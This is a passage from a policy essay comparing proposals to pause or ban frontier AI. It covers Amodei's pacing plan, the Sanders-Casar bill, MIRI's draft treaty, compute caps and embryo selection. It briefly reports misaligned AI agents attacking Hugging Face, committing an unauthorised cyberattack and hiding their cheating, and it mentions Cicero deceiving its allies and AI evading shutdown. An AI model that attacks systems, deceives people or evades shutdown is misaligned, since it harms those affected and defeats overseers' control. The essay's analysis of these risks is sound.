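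Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks the letter should ideally have been uncontroversial. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, he argues that people may need to steer AI development in many possible futures, and that it will be too late to start preparing once the need arises.

State legislators went further in September. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind what they call the country's three strongest frontier AI safety laws asked the laboratories to set up a pacing agreement immediately and to cooperate until progress on alignment and safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capability.

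Amodei's essay appeared later that month. He had two reasons for changing his mind about speed: AI was beginning to help build the next generation of AI, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
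2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise get in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step. Amodei is explicit that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress.

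He also thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?" Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, he argues, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a fair point about alignment research but a weaker objection to the 2023 letter. Its signatories also wanted new regulators, audits and a way to track large collections of chips, and governments could have started on all of these without a dangerous model to study.

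Amodei and the people who want enhanced researchers also disagree about what the time is for. If it is for studying powerful models, the best moment to slow down is as late as is safe. If it is for raising and educating cleverer people, having powerful models doesn't help, and it would have been better to stop years ago.

At the end of November, Amodei turned the plan into principles for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, repeats that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Under these principles, as described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. Regulators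 could also block the training or release of models that passed capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei proposes no values for them.

That last rule is closer to a ban than Amodei makes it sound. If safety research stalled, nobody could train a model above the threshold until progress resumed. PauseAI's demand works in much the same way. How close the rule came to a ban would depend on where the agency set the threshold and how much evidence of safety it required.

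Anthropic's voluntary steps are far more modest. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and as an experiment it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later ones more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first understood Amodei to be proposing 50, which he already considered too fast, and now thinks 85 is closer. If dangerous capabilities were six generations of models away, as Häggström supposes for the sake of argument, six 14-day waits would add twelve weeks.

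Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports other criticisms. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI likes many of the proposals but says the only federal bill Anthropic has backed would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody knows how to reliably judge what a model might do in future, so case-by-case approval could let companies continue dangerously with official permission.

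Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Amodei has to believe companies can make the risk acceptable through operational excellence and moderate caution. If they can, a year or two of careful work might be very valuable, but it would achieve little if alignment needs ideas that today's researchers are unable to find, as Yudkowsky thinks.

### Whether "until it is safe" means never

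Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The 2025 *Statement* instead calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The two rules lead to the same decision when the evidence is clear. While the evidence is unclear, which could be for a very long time, companies could continue under Amodei's rule but could not start under the *Statement*'s.

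Stuart Russell, who supports the *Statement*, denied that the second rule was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. He called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The title of Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* loosely implies a time limit. Russell's description would fit the way governments treat medicines. Selling a new drug is illegal until regulators approve it, but nobody calls this a ban, because companies know what trials to run and many drugs pass. No such trials exist for superintelligence, and until they do, a company would experience the rule as a ban.

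The length of such a ban would depend on how likely people were to meet the condition. With a one-in-ten chance each year, the ban would last ten years on average. With a one-in-a-hundred chance, it would last a century on average, and most adults alive at the start would not live to see it end. Two people could therefore fully agree with the *Statement* while one expected a short delay and the other a permanent ban.

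PauseAI's proposals are ambiguous in the same way. The October 2024 version accepts that alignment may be unsolvable, in which case "we should never allow training of such systems". The next version, from February 2025, calls the measure a "temporary pause" and no longer names GPT-4 in the headline demand. The conditions of safety and democratic control stayed the same, so "temporary" expresses a hope that people will meet them. *Mitigating pause failures*, another PauseAI text, describes the group's proposal as a ban on developing the largest general models. A 2026 campaign page shifts the burden of proof to the companies by asking for a pause until they can prove their case to independent evaluators.

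According to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), Stop AI wants governments to agree on a permanent and binding international ban because it believes no experiment could show that an AGI will stay safe forever. The group also wants a US agency to protect people from AI, and would require the agency's staff to believe that controlling AGI is impossible.

The claim about experiments is true, but the same reasoning would rule out bridges, since no experiment shows that a bridge will stand forever. Engineers rely on a theory of how bridges behave and accept a small risk of being wrong. Stop AI can reply that a collapsing bridge doesn't kill everyone. That is a good reason to demand an extremely low risk from AGI, but not certainty, because humanity also runs some risk of extinction without AGI.

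Sanders's data-center bill sets conditions for ending its moratorium that would be easy to verify. Congress would first have to pass laws under which the federal government reviews AI products before their release, workers share in the gains, and new data centers don't raise electricity bills, harm the environment or get built without local consent. One of those laws would have to state expressly that the moratorium was over. But the review process could be ineffective, and Congress could meet every condition without anyone understanding alignment any better. A later Congress could also repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions. A "permanent" ban has no built-in end, but legislators could repeal it too.

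### Why some would stop AGI and others only superintelligence

The 2025 *Statement* seeks to prohibit superintelligence but not AGI, so it would not cover a machine that merely matched a good engineer, lawyer or biologist. Superintelligence is a reasonable target for people who fear extinction or permanent loss of control, because they think nobody could switch it off. The narrower target also keeps the support of people who hope that less powerful AI will cure diseases.

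Stop AI wants the line much lower, partly because AGI might soon turn itself into superintelligence and partly because it would do plenty of harm on its own. A machine as good as an average accountant could put average accountants out of work, and mass unemployment is one of the group's main reasons for a ban. Stop AI would begin by outlawing neural networks trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, roughly what GPT-4 needed, and then reduce the limit to 10¹². The lower figure looks like a mistake, because the group compares it with the speed of IBM's Watson, a computer that won a television quiz in 2011. Speed is measured in operations per second, and a modern phone can do 10¹² operations in about a second. As a limit on the total operations used in training, 10¹² would rule out AlphaFold and nearly every other useful neural network.

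A better argument for banning AI below the level of superintelligence doesn't depend on jobs. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that the key thresholds beyond human intelligence may not be obvious and that nobody can calculate in advance what happens when. If developers can't tell how close they are to superintelligence, a law that forbids only superintelligence may not stop them before they build it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) follows this reasoning in its draft articles, which would require states to ban human-level AI and AGI as well as superintelligence, and to lower the limits on computation as better algorithms made the same amount more dangerous.

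Amodei's waiting period would come between AGI and superintelligence. Companies could build very capable systems but would have to wait before using them to build better ones. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, quoted by Common Dreams, says the proposed waits would still let the industry get dangerously close to the line.

The case for enhancement depends heavily on whether a ban covers AGI or only superintelligence. A ban on superintelligence alone would let companies build machines as good as the best living alignment researchers and run thousands of them. Anyone who trusted those machines would see little need to spend decades producing smarter humans. Yudkowsky and Soares don't trust them, so they need development to stop before AGI.

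### Ending a ban when people improve

Nearly everyone in the table would end the halt because of some change in the machines or the rules. This is often true even of people who work with MIRI's ideas. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) draws on MIRI's research to propose a treaty halting AI development, partly to allow time to develop safe AI practices. Yudkowsky and Soares add another reason to end the halt, a change in the people doing the work.

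Supporters of the ban would lift it once people had good reason to trust a solution to alignment, which is much the same condition PauseAI sets. The existence of cleverer people wouldn't be enough, because they might study alignment for thirty years and conclude that it was hopeless, and then the ban should stay. If ordinary researchers solved the problem first, the ban should end without waiting for enhancement. Enhancement adds a view about who could find the solution and a plan for the years of waiting. It also makes a stop of six months, or Amodei's year or two, nearly useless.

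Ordinary intelligence tests would be of little help to governments trying to recognise the first stage. On the usual scale, about one person in twenty million would have an IQ of 180, which Wei Dai gave as the lower bound of von Neumann's level. That is some 400 people worldwide, too few to standardise a test on. Officials would do better to look at what the researchers had achieved.

Yudkowsky and Soares care most about whether the researchers know when they are right. Officials could test that too, by asking for predictions about experiments on weak, safe AI systems and counting how often the confident ones failed. If the researchers made 3,000 independent predictions with near certainty and all of them came true, officials could be 95% confident that the researchers were wrong less than about once in a thousand times on questions of that kind. But the prediction that matters, that the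 first superintelligence will be safe, is a different kind of question, because no weak system has the same opportunities to cause harm.

Regulators who tested the AI directly would face the same difficulty, even if it passed 3,000 safety tests in a row. Either way, someone has to draw a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence. The enhancement view has a modest advantage because a government can watch people's judgement for decades, on many subjects, before relying on it.

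Governments could reduce the risk of a mistake by having several groups of enhanced researchers work separately, perhaps in rival countries, so that each had a reason to look for the others' errors. If all the groups endorsed the same design, their agreement would closely resemble the broad scientific consensus that the *Statement* requires. A person could therefore sign the *Statement* and also support enhancement as a way to make that consensus more trustworthy.

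The *Statement* also requires strong public support, which is the easiest condition to confirm because a government can hold a referendum. But voters could check the researchers' claim no better than officials could, so a large majority in favour would show only that the public trusted the researchers.

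## What a ban would forbid, and how long it could hold

A legal ban has to specify which machines it covers and how officials would recognise them. Sanders and Casar attempted this in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day.

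### The Sanders-Casar bill

The bill would permanently prohibit anyone from building or deploying superintelligence. Under the definition given in Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), a system counts if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI* reports that owning or funding such a system would also be illegal.

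The bill would also ban weaker systems that have "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. HK01 also lists evading shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks.

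The bill would also immediately pause work on advanced AI. It generally defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the figure every year. During the pause, nobody could train or modify such a system, fine-tune it with a further, smaller round of training, or deploy it if it wasn't already on the market. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure to decide which general-purpose models are subject to extra safety requirements. The research institute Epoch AI had counted more than thirty models above that threshold by the middle of 2025.

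The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had set its safety rules. Leaving the department empty would therefore prolong the pause, so a president who disliked the law would do better to fill the posts quickly with people who would write weak rules.

From then on, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains that officials could also order a dangerous system to be disconnected from the internet, altered or disabled.

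Decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and other employees could lose the right to work in the industry for ten years. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as forced dissolution and loss of its charter. Unlike the strict liability that Aguirre proposes, these penalties would apply whether or not the system had hurt anyone.

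In American criminal law, a person is usually reckless if she knows about a serious risk and ignores it. This standard suits AI fairly well, because developers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. An engineer whose model turned out far more capable than expected would probably not go to prison, but a chief executive who had read the warnings and gone ahead might. The rule could also give executives a reason not to look for warnings, so its effectiveness would depend heavily on how much the department demanded in the plans companies had to file beforehand.

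### Matching humans or exceeding them

An early summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence more broadly, as any system whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The definition in the bill's announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only systems that exceed human performance across most domains.

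The early summary would have banned AGI by classing it as superintelligence, while the later definition excludes a machine that only matches humans. The sponsors may not have meant this change as a concession. A 3 September press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders already used the phrase "surpass human intelligence" and linked to a summary of the bill, so both wordings seem to have been in circulation at once.

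Suppose regulators list a hundred kinds of mental work. A machine that exactly equals human experts at all hundred would meet the early definition but not the later one. A machine that beats the experts at 51 and does very badly at the other 49 would be superintelligence under a literal reading of the later definition, though hardly anyone would call it an AGI.

AI systems are better at some tasks than others, so one that matched people at their hardest tasks would probably be well ahead of them at many of the rest. It would also be fast. If a program designs bridges as well as a good engineer but takes ten minutes instead of three months, it arguably exceeds her performance. If regulators counted speed, nearly every AGI would be illegal under the later definition too, but if they judged only the quality of the finished design, they would allow the program.

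The bill's meaning also depends on which humans the regulator compares systems with. A typical adult knows little tax law or organic chemistry and can't translate Portuguese, so a good chatbot already beats her at most subjects, though it doesn't beat the best specialist in each. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that regulators would have to decide when improvements across a wide enough range of abilities become unacceptable. They could make this decision far less arbitrary by publishing a set of tests and naming the group of people whose scores a system must not beat.

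### What would happen to existing models

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that the company's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, might count as AGI. If it does, the early definition would have made it illegal, and the new agency would have had to supervise its destruction. Under the later definition, Astra would probably be illegal if compared with typical adults, but probably legal if compared with the best specialist in every field.

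The rule on precursor characteristics might cover it anyway. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face carried out an unauthorised cyberattack and, according to Axios, tried to hide their cheating, which are two of the listed traits. Casar says the bill would also immediately halt AI that can develop new AI in place of humans, and the leading companies already use their models for part of that work. To keep selling such a model, a company would have to remove the dangerous ability under the department's supervision. Engineers can train a model to refuse a request, but they don't have a dependable way to delete the underlying skill. A model that can find weaknesses in a network to repair them can also use that skill to break in.

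Read broadly, the rule would cover some very modest software. In 2022 Meta built Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy, and researchers later found that it misled its allies. It had some capacity to deceive humans, but few people would call it a step towards superintelligence. The department would need to set a level of ability for each trait, and depending on the levels it chose, it could ban most of the strongest models or hardly any.

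The pause would be less strict about released models. Customers could presumably keep using them, and according to Tom's Guide, existing chatbots would not automatically be prohibited. But the ban on modification has a safety drawback, because taken literally it would stop a company from retraining a model after discovering that it gave dangerous advice. An exception for safety repairs would solve this, but it would also give companies a reason to describe every improvement as a repair.

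### The bill's prospects

Both versions of the bill were still in committee at the end of November, and they expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill that month, when he will be in the Senate majority. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who helped introduce the House version, wants her party to take up the pause and the ban on the first day of the new Congress.

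The November elections improved the bill's chances, but they still aren't good. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so Sanders would need at least four Republicans even if every Democrat supported the bill. President Trump could then veto it. One of his executive orders rules out compulsory licences for new models, and the bill's charters are compulsory licences. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and, in a full House, 290 representatives. Unless Trump changes his mind, the ban is unlikely to become law before the next president takes office in January 2029.

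Some people at the AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, told the Associated Press that a ban would be good "for the foreseeable future", according to the Los Angeles Times. His statement only partly endorses the bill, which bans superintelligence permanently. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wants a more measured approach.

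### The British bill and MIRI's draft agreement

The sponsor of the British bill argues from national sovereignty and, in a speech quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, called superintelligence "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" that could seize control of critical infrastructure. The worry is reasonable, but a superintelligence in an American data centre could presumably attack British power stations just as easily. A British law would have some effect because Google DeepMind is based in London, though Google could move the work to another country. ControlAI says it is working with legislators elsewhere on similar bans, which would make moving harder.

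MIRI's draft international agreement of November 2025 would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the American bill's threshold. It would also prohibit using more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations and accept monitoring.

Inspectors would enforce the limits by tracking chips. Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s would have to sit in a declared, monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that companies used for many of the large training runs of 2023 and 2024. It can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak, and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so someone running sixteen of them outside a monitored facility would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

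The draft also restricts research. This is the most intrusive part of MIRI's plan, and the American sponsors' summary doesn't mention it. Scientists could not work on techniques that would help people evade the inspectors, or on methods that would bring superintelligence closer, including more efficient ways to train general models.

### How a fixed cap loses its effect

Aguirre's caps, like any fixed limit, would weaken as AI methods became more efficient. Suppose that each year, training an equally good model takes a third as much computation as the year before. After two years, a developer who stays under the cap could train a model that would originally have taken 9 times as much computation. After ten years, the multiple would be 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

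To prevent this, governments would have to divide the cap by three every year. The table starts from the American bill's figure of 10²⁵ and assumes that chips get no faster.

| Years into the ban | What a fixed cap allows, in today's terms | Cap needed to hold the line | H100s needed to reach the lowered cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 3,200 for 90 days |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 360 for 90 days |
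| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁷ | 4.1 × 10²² | 13 for 90 days |
| 10 | 5.9 × 10²⁹ | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 1 for five days |
| 20 | 3.5 × 10³⁴ | 2.9 × 10¹⁵ | 1 for seven seconds |

A determined inspector could find a cluster of 3,200 H100s, which draws about as much power as a few thousand homes, but nobody could find every machine able to run one chip for five days. A falling cap would therefore become harder to enforce each year and would soon forbid ordinary scientific computing as well. MIRI's lower starting point delays the problem by only about two years. After five years at the same rate of progress, the sixteen chips in the basement would need about a week to train a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today.

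The rate of progress is uncertain. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a probable range of five to fourteen months. Halving every eight months increases efficiency by a factor of 2.8 a year, or about 33,000 in a decade. Over the same decade, halving every fourteen months gives a factor of 380, and halving every five months gives 17 million. In January 2025 Amodei guessed that the rate had reached about a factor of four a year, which comes to a million over ten years.

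A pause that began at 10²⁵ operations would not have covered DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024. The model did better than the original GPT-4 on most standard tests, though its training took only about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, around a sixth of what outside analysts think GPT-4 needed.

Efficiency would probably improve more slowly under a ban, because companies find many of their improvements by running large experiments, which would stop, and some of the best-paid researchers would leave for other work. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT argued in 2025 that most of the measured gains appear only in very large training runs, and that small models have improved much less. If so, a low cap would remain effective for longer than the table suggests.

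The gains also can't go on forever, since nobody will train a capable model in seven seconds on one chip. But they might continue until AGI can be trained with less computation than the cap allows. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to do what a human brain does, though he also found figures a hundred times higher or lower plausible. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, twenty years of growing up take about 6 × 10²³ operations, which is below both the American threshold and MIRI's. This total leaves out evolution, which contributed much of the brain's ability before the child was born. Even so, the estimate gives no reason to think that human-level learning must take more than 10²⁵ operations.

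OpenAI would move the limit in the opposite direction. TechRadar reports that the company has described gradually raising limits on intelligence as safety techniques improve. A supporter of MIRI's plan could accept this in principle, since both approaches would tie the limit to what people know about safety. But if safety research made no progress, OpenAI would have to lower the limit on computation to keep the limit on capability the same.

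If efficiency improves at anything like the rates of the past decade, a cap on computation alone can't last long enough for Yudkowsky and Soares's plan, so they also need the restrictions on research. The American bill's annual adjustment would help for some years. Its rules on dangerous abilities apply to models of any size, but officials can apply them only to models they know exist.

Governments have restricted research before. Since 1946 American law has treated information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case when a newspaper published similar information. The secrecy still slowed the spread of the bomb, partly because a country that knows the design also needs uranium or plutonium. A better training algorithm,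 however, could run on chips that people already own. Still, a ban would achieve a good deal without keeping every idea secret if universities and companies stopped paying thousands of people to look for better algorithms.

### Whether rivals would carry on

The most common objection to an American ban is that other countries, especially China, would ignore it. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was ahead of China by a lot. TechRadar makes the milder point that a purely American policy might just help overseas competitors. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. He answered that no other industry gets to set safety rules based on its own tolerance for risk. This is a fair reply to companies that prefer voluntary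 promises, but it doesn't address the objection about China.

Competition from rivals makes a permanent ban harder to defend than a temporary pause. If American companies are a year ahead and stop for six months, they lose at most half of their lead. If they stop forever, any serious rival will eventually pass them. The bill's permanent ban therefore depends on its international provisions, under which the Department of Artificial Intelligence would work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere.

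In the meantime, the United States could slow its rivals by limiting their access to chips. Nvidia designs most of the best ones, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures them using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Sanders and Casar name export controls among the policies they would use. These controls would matter more during a pause, because if American companies bought fewer chips, Nvidia would look for other customers.

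Restricted chips still reach China, though. Lau and colleagues report allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company and major Nvidia customer, helped supply them. Members of both parties have responded by pressing for stricter controls. Scarcity also gives Chinese engineers a reason to find more efficient methods, as DeepSeek did. Chip controls could probably keep China behind for some years, but they would lose their effect for the same reason a fixed cap does.

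Supporters of a ban also argue that China has as much to lose as anyone, because a superintelligence that nobody controls would not benefit the country that built it. How much this should persuade a government depends on how likely it thinks it is to win. Suppose victory is worth 1, and losing the race or losing control of the system is worth 0. If two countries are equally likely to win, and the winner's system has a chance *p* of escaping control, racing is worth (1 − *p*)/2 to each. That is at most a half, so both should prefer a reliable agreement if they think life without superintelligence is worth more than half as much as victory.

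A country that expects to win has more reason to race. If it puts its chances at 90% and values life under the agreement at 0.7, it should race unless *p* is above about 22%. Trump's confidence that America is far ahead is therefore a reason for him to refuse an agreement that China, with fewer chips, ought to want. To accept it, he would have to believe that the danger of losing control was large, or that the lead was smaller than he says. The Hugging Face attack is some evidence that the danger is large, and models like DeepSeek-V3 are some evidence that the lead is smaller.

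All of this depends on each side being able to tell whether the other is cheating. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history. The treaty had no inspectors, and Western governments didn't learn the full extent of the programme until defectors described it around 1990. Large data centres are much easier to find than the fermenters used to grow germs, because they need a lot of power and specialised chips. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, wants an agreement that starts with basic inspections and safety standards.

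If a country refused to join, the others would have to decide how forcefully to respond. MIRI's draft provides for sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disable a violator's AI facilities. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. A coalition might credibly threaten a small state with this, but it could hardly bomb China without risking a nuclear war, which is why MIRI wants China to help lead the agreement from the beginning. Even if China joined, inspections would get harder as training became more efficient. Inspectors would at first look for warehouses full of chips, but twenty years later, when the first children born under the ban were old enough to join a laboratory, a violation might need only enough chips to fill a cupboard.

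## How much humans could be improved, and how soon

Yudkowsky and Soares want researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) sets a more definite target of many people whose thinking ability is seven standard deviations above average, which is an IQ of 205 at 15 points per standard deviation. Such a person would be born by chance about once in a trillion births, and only a little over 100 billion people have ever lived. Benson-Tilsen treats IQ as a very imperfect but sufficient stand-in for the ability to solve hard problems.

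If people could be much cleverer, why hasn't evolution already made them so? Benson-Tilsen discusses this under the name "Algernon's law", after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*. If evolution could have made some change to the brain and didn't, the change probably wouldn't have given our ancestors more surviving children, and may have given them fewer. But some of the disadvantages no longer matter. A brain that burned another 100 calories a day could have been fatal in a famine, but today a person could make up the difference by eating a banana. A reader commenting on Benson-Tilsen's *Overview* added that some improvements may be missing only because they haven't had long enough to spread.

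Benson-Tilsen admits that he made up the numbers in his summary table. His account of the obstacles is more useful, and for several methods, laboratory results give some idea of how large they are.

### Embryo selection

Companies already sell embryo selection. A couple goes through IVF, a laboratory reads the DNA of a few cells from each embryo, and a computer combines many small genetic differences into a polygenic score for each trait. The parents then choose which embryo to implant. According to NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026), Orchid calculates only health risks, Herasight also predicts IQ and height, and Nucleus Genomics offers predictions for traits as minor as left-handedness. The service can cost up to $50,000, plus thousands more for IVF. The companies say they have scored thousands of embryos and helped create dozens of babies, possibly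 hundreds.

If parents pick the highest-scoring of *n* embryos, the expected gain over picking one at random is about

*i* × 15 × √(R²/2) IQ points.

R² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score predicts among unrelated people. If R² is 0.10, the part of IQ that the score can predict has a standard deviation of 15 × √0.10, or 4.7 points. Only half of a population's genetic variation occurs between children of the same parents, so the formula halves R², which reduces the standard deviation to 3.4 points. The formula then multiplies this by *i*, the number of standard deviations by which the best of *n* random draws is expected to exceed the average. *i* is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten, so the expected gain is about 4 points with five embryos and 5 with ten.

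The gain grows slowly with the number of embryos. For a thousand embryos *i* is only 3.24, so going from ten embryos to a thousand would roughly double the gain.

The formula assumes that parents pair up at random, but clever people tend to marry each other, which makes their embryos more alike than the formula predicts. A much more important assumption is that the score works as well between siblings as between strangers. Among strangers, a score can do well partly by picking up ancestry or family background. If educated parents pass on certain genetic variants and also fill the house with books, the variants will predict IQ even if it was the books that raised it. A couple's embryos would all grow up in the same house, so this part of the prediction is useless for choosing between them.

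Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs*, tested this on 3,306 pairs of non-identical twins in England and Wales. For cognitive and educational traits, about half of the score's predictive power came from differences between families. Because they measured predictive power by correlation, the expected gain also falls by about half. For height, nearly all of the predictive power remained when twins were compared with each other. Geneticists adjust their scores statistically for ancestry, but *Within-sibling attenuation of polygenic risk score accuracy* (2026) found that adding more of this adjustment did not consistently reduce the loss of accuracy between siblings, so a company has to test its score on actual siblings.

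The table applies the formula to several estimates of accuracy.

| Accuracy of the score | R² to use for siblings | Gain with 5 embryos | Gain with 10 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, assumed to hold between siblings | 0.10 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| 12% among strangers, with the correlation halved | 0.03 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Published scores, measured between siblings | 0.049 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Herasight's score, as tested on siblings | 0.126 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
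| Herasight's score, corrected for a noisy test | 0.20 | 5.5 | 7.3 |
| Estimated ceiling for scores of this kind | 0.14 | 4.6 | 6.1 |

The 12% comes from *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’*, which combined published scores for intelligence and education to predict general ability at age 25. Benson-Tilsen also relies on a score that predicts just over 12%, so his figure is about right for unrelated people. The statistical geneticist Sasha Gusev gives the 4.9% and the 14% ceiling in his essay *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. He took the ceiling from Howe and colleagues' *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects* (2022), which drew on 77,832 groups of siblings.

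### What the companies claim

Karavani and colleagues (2019) made the first careful estimate, in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, and it was low. They simulated embryos from the genomes of real people and found that screening would add about 2.5 IQ points on average. They assumed five embryos, the typical number from one round of IVF, according to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*. They also tested the method on real families with an average of ten children. The child with the highest genetic score for height had grown up to be the tallest in only a quarter of these families, compared with about a tenth expected from random guessing.

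Herasight claims much more. It tested its score on 4,642 pairs of British siblings and found a correlation of 0.355 with a reasoning test of only thirteen questions. People who take the test twice often get quite different results. After correcting for this noise and including a smaller group of American children, the company estimates a correlation of about 0.45 with underlying ability. By the formula, this implies a gain of about 7 points with ten embryos.

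The correction is reasonable, since parents care about a child's ability and not her luck on a test. But the corrected figure of 7 points isn't directly comparable with Gusev's ceiling of 6, which uses uncorrected tests. Herasight's uncorrected figure of 12.6% is about two and a half times what published scores achieve between siblings, and nine-tenths of the ceiling. That would mean the company has captured nearly everything a score of this kind can. This may be true, because the ceiling is an estimate and Herasight worked hard to get better measurements from the British data. But the company keeps its method secret, so nobody outside can build the same score and check it.

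Live Science (2026) points out that there is no agreed standard for how accurate a genetic score must be before it is used on embryos, and that misleading advertising has few consequences in practice. Susan Klugman, a former president of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, told NPR that current evidence doesn't support the accuracy, safety or clinical value of these scores, especially for complicated traits like IQ. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (2025) concluded that the screening isn't ready for clinical use. Its ethics committee, in *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)*, said doctors should not use it to select nonmedical traits at all. Polyakov (2026), in *Want a tall, smart child?*, calls the likely benefits minimal.

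Most of this criticism is compatible with a real average gain of 3 to 7 points, because an average gain is a poor guide to how one child will turn out. Siblings' IQs typically differ by more than 10 points. If selection adds 5 points on average, a sibling from a randomly chosen embryo would still have a higher IQ than the selected child more than a third of the time. Gusev notes that the same person's score changes by about 8 points between two tests a month apart.

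People have long disagreed about the ceiling. Gwern, an independent writer who published a long cost-benefit analysis of the subject, put it at 9 points for ten embryos, because he took common genetic differences to explain a third of the variation in IQ. The one-third figure came from unrelated people, which probably explains much of the gap between his ceiling and Gusev's. Studies of twins suggest that genes explain more, about 66% of the variation at age 17 in the British twins that Lin and colleagues used. If a score could predict all of that variation, choosing the best of ten embryos would add 13 points. Rare variants that present scores miss probably account for part of the difference, and twin studies may account for another part by overstating the role of genes. Geneticists haven't settled how much each contributes.

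None of these estimated gains would produce the researchers Yudkowsky and Soares want. If every child came from the best of ten embryos and gained 5 points, the share of people at von Neumann's level, an IQ of 180 or more, would rise from about one in 20 million to about one in 5 million. In a country with as many births as the United States, fewer than one such child would be born each year, so it would be cheaper to find people who are already at that level.

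### Repeated selection
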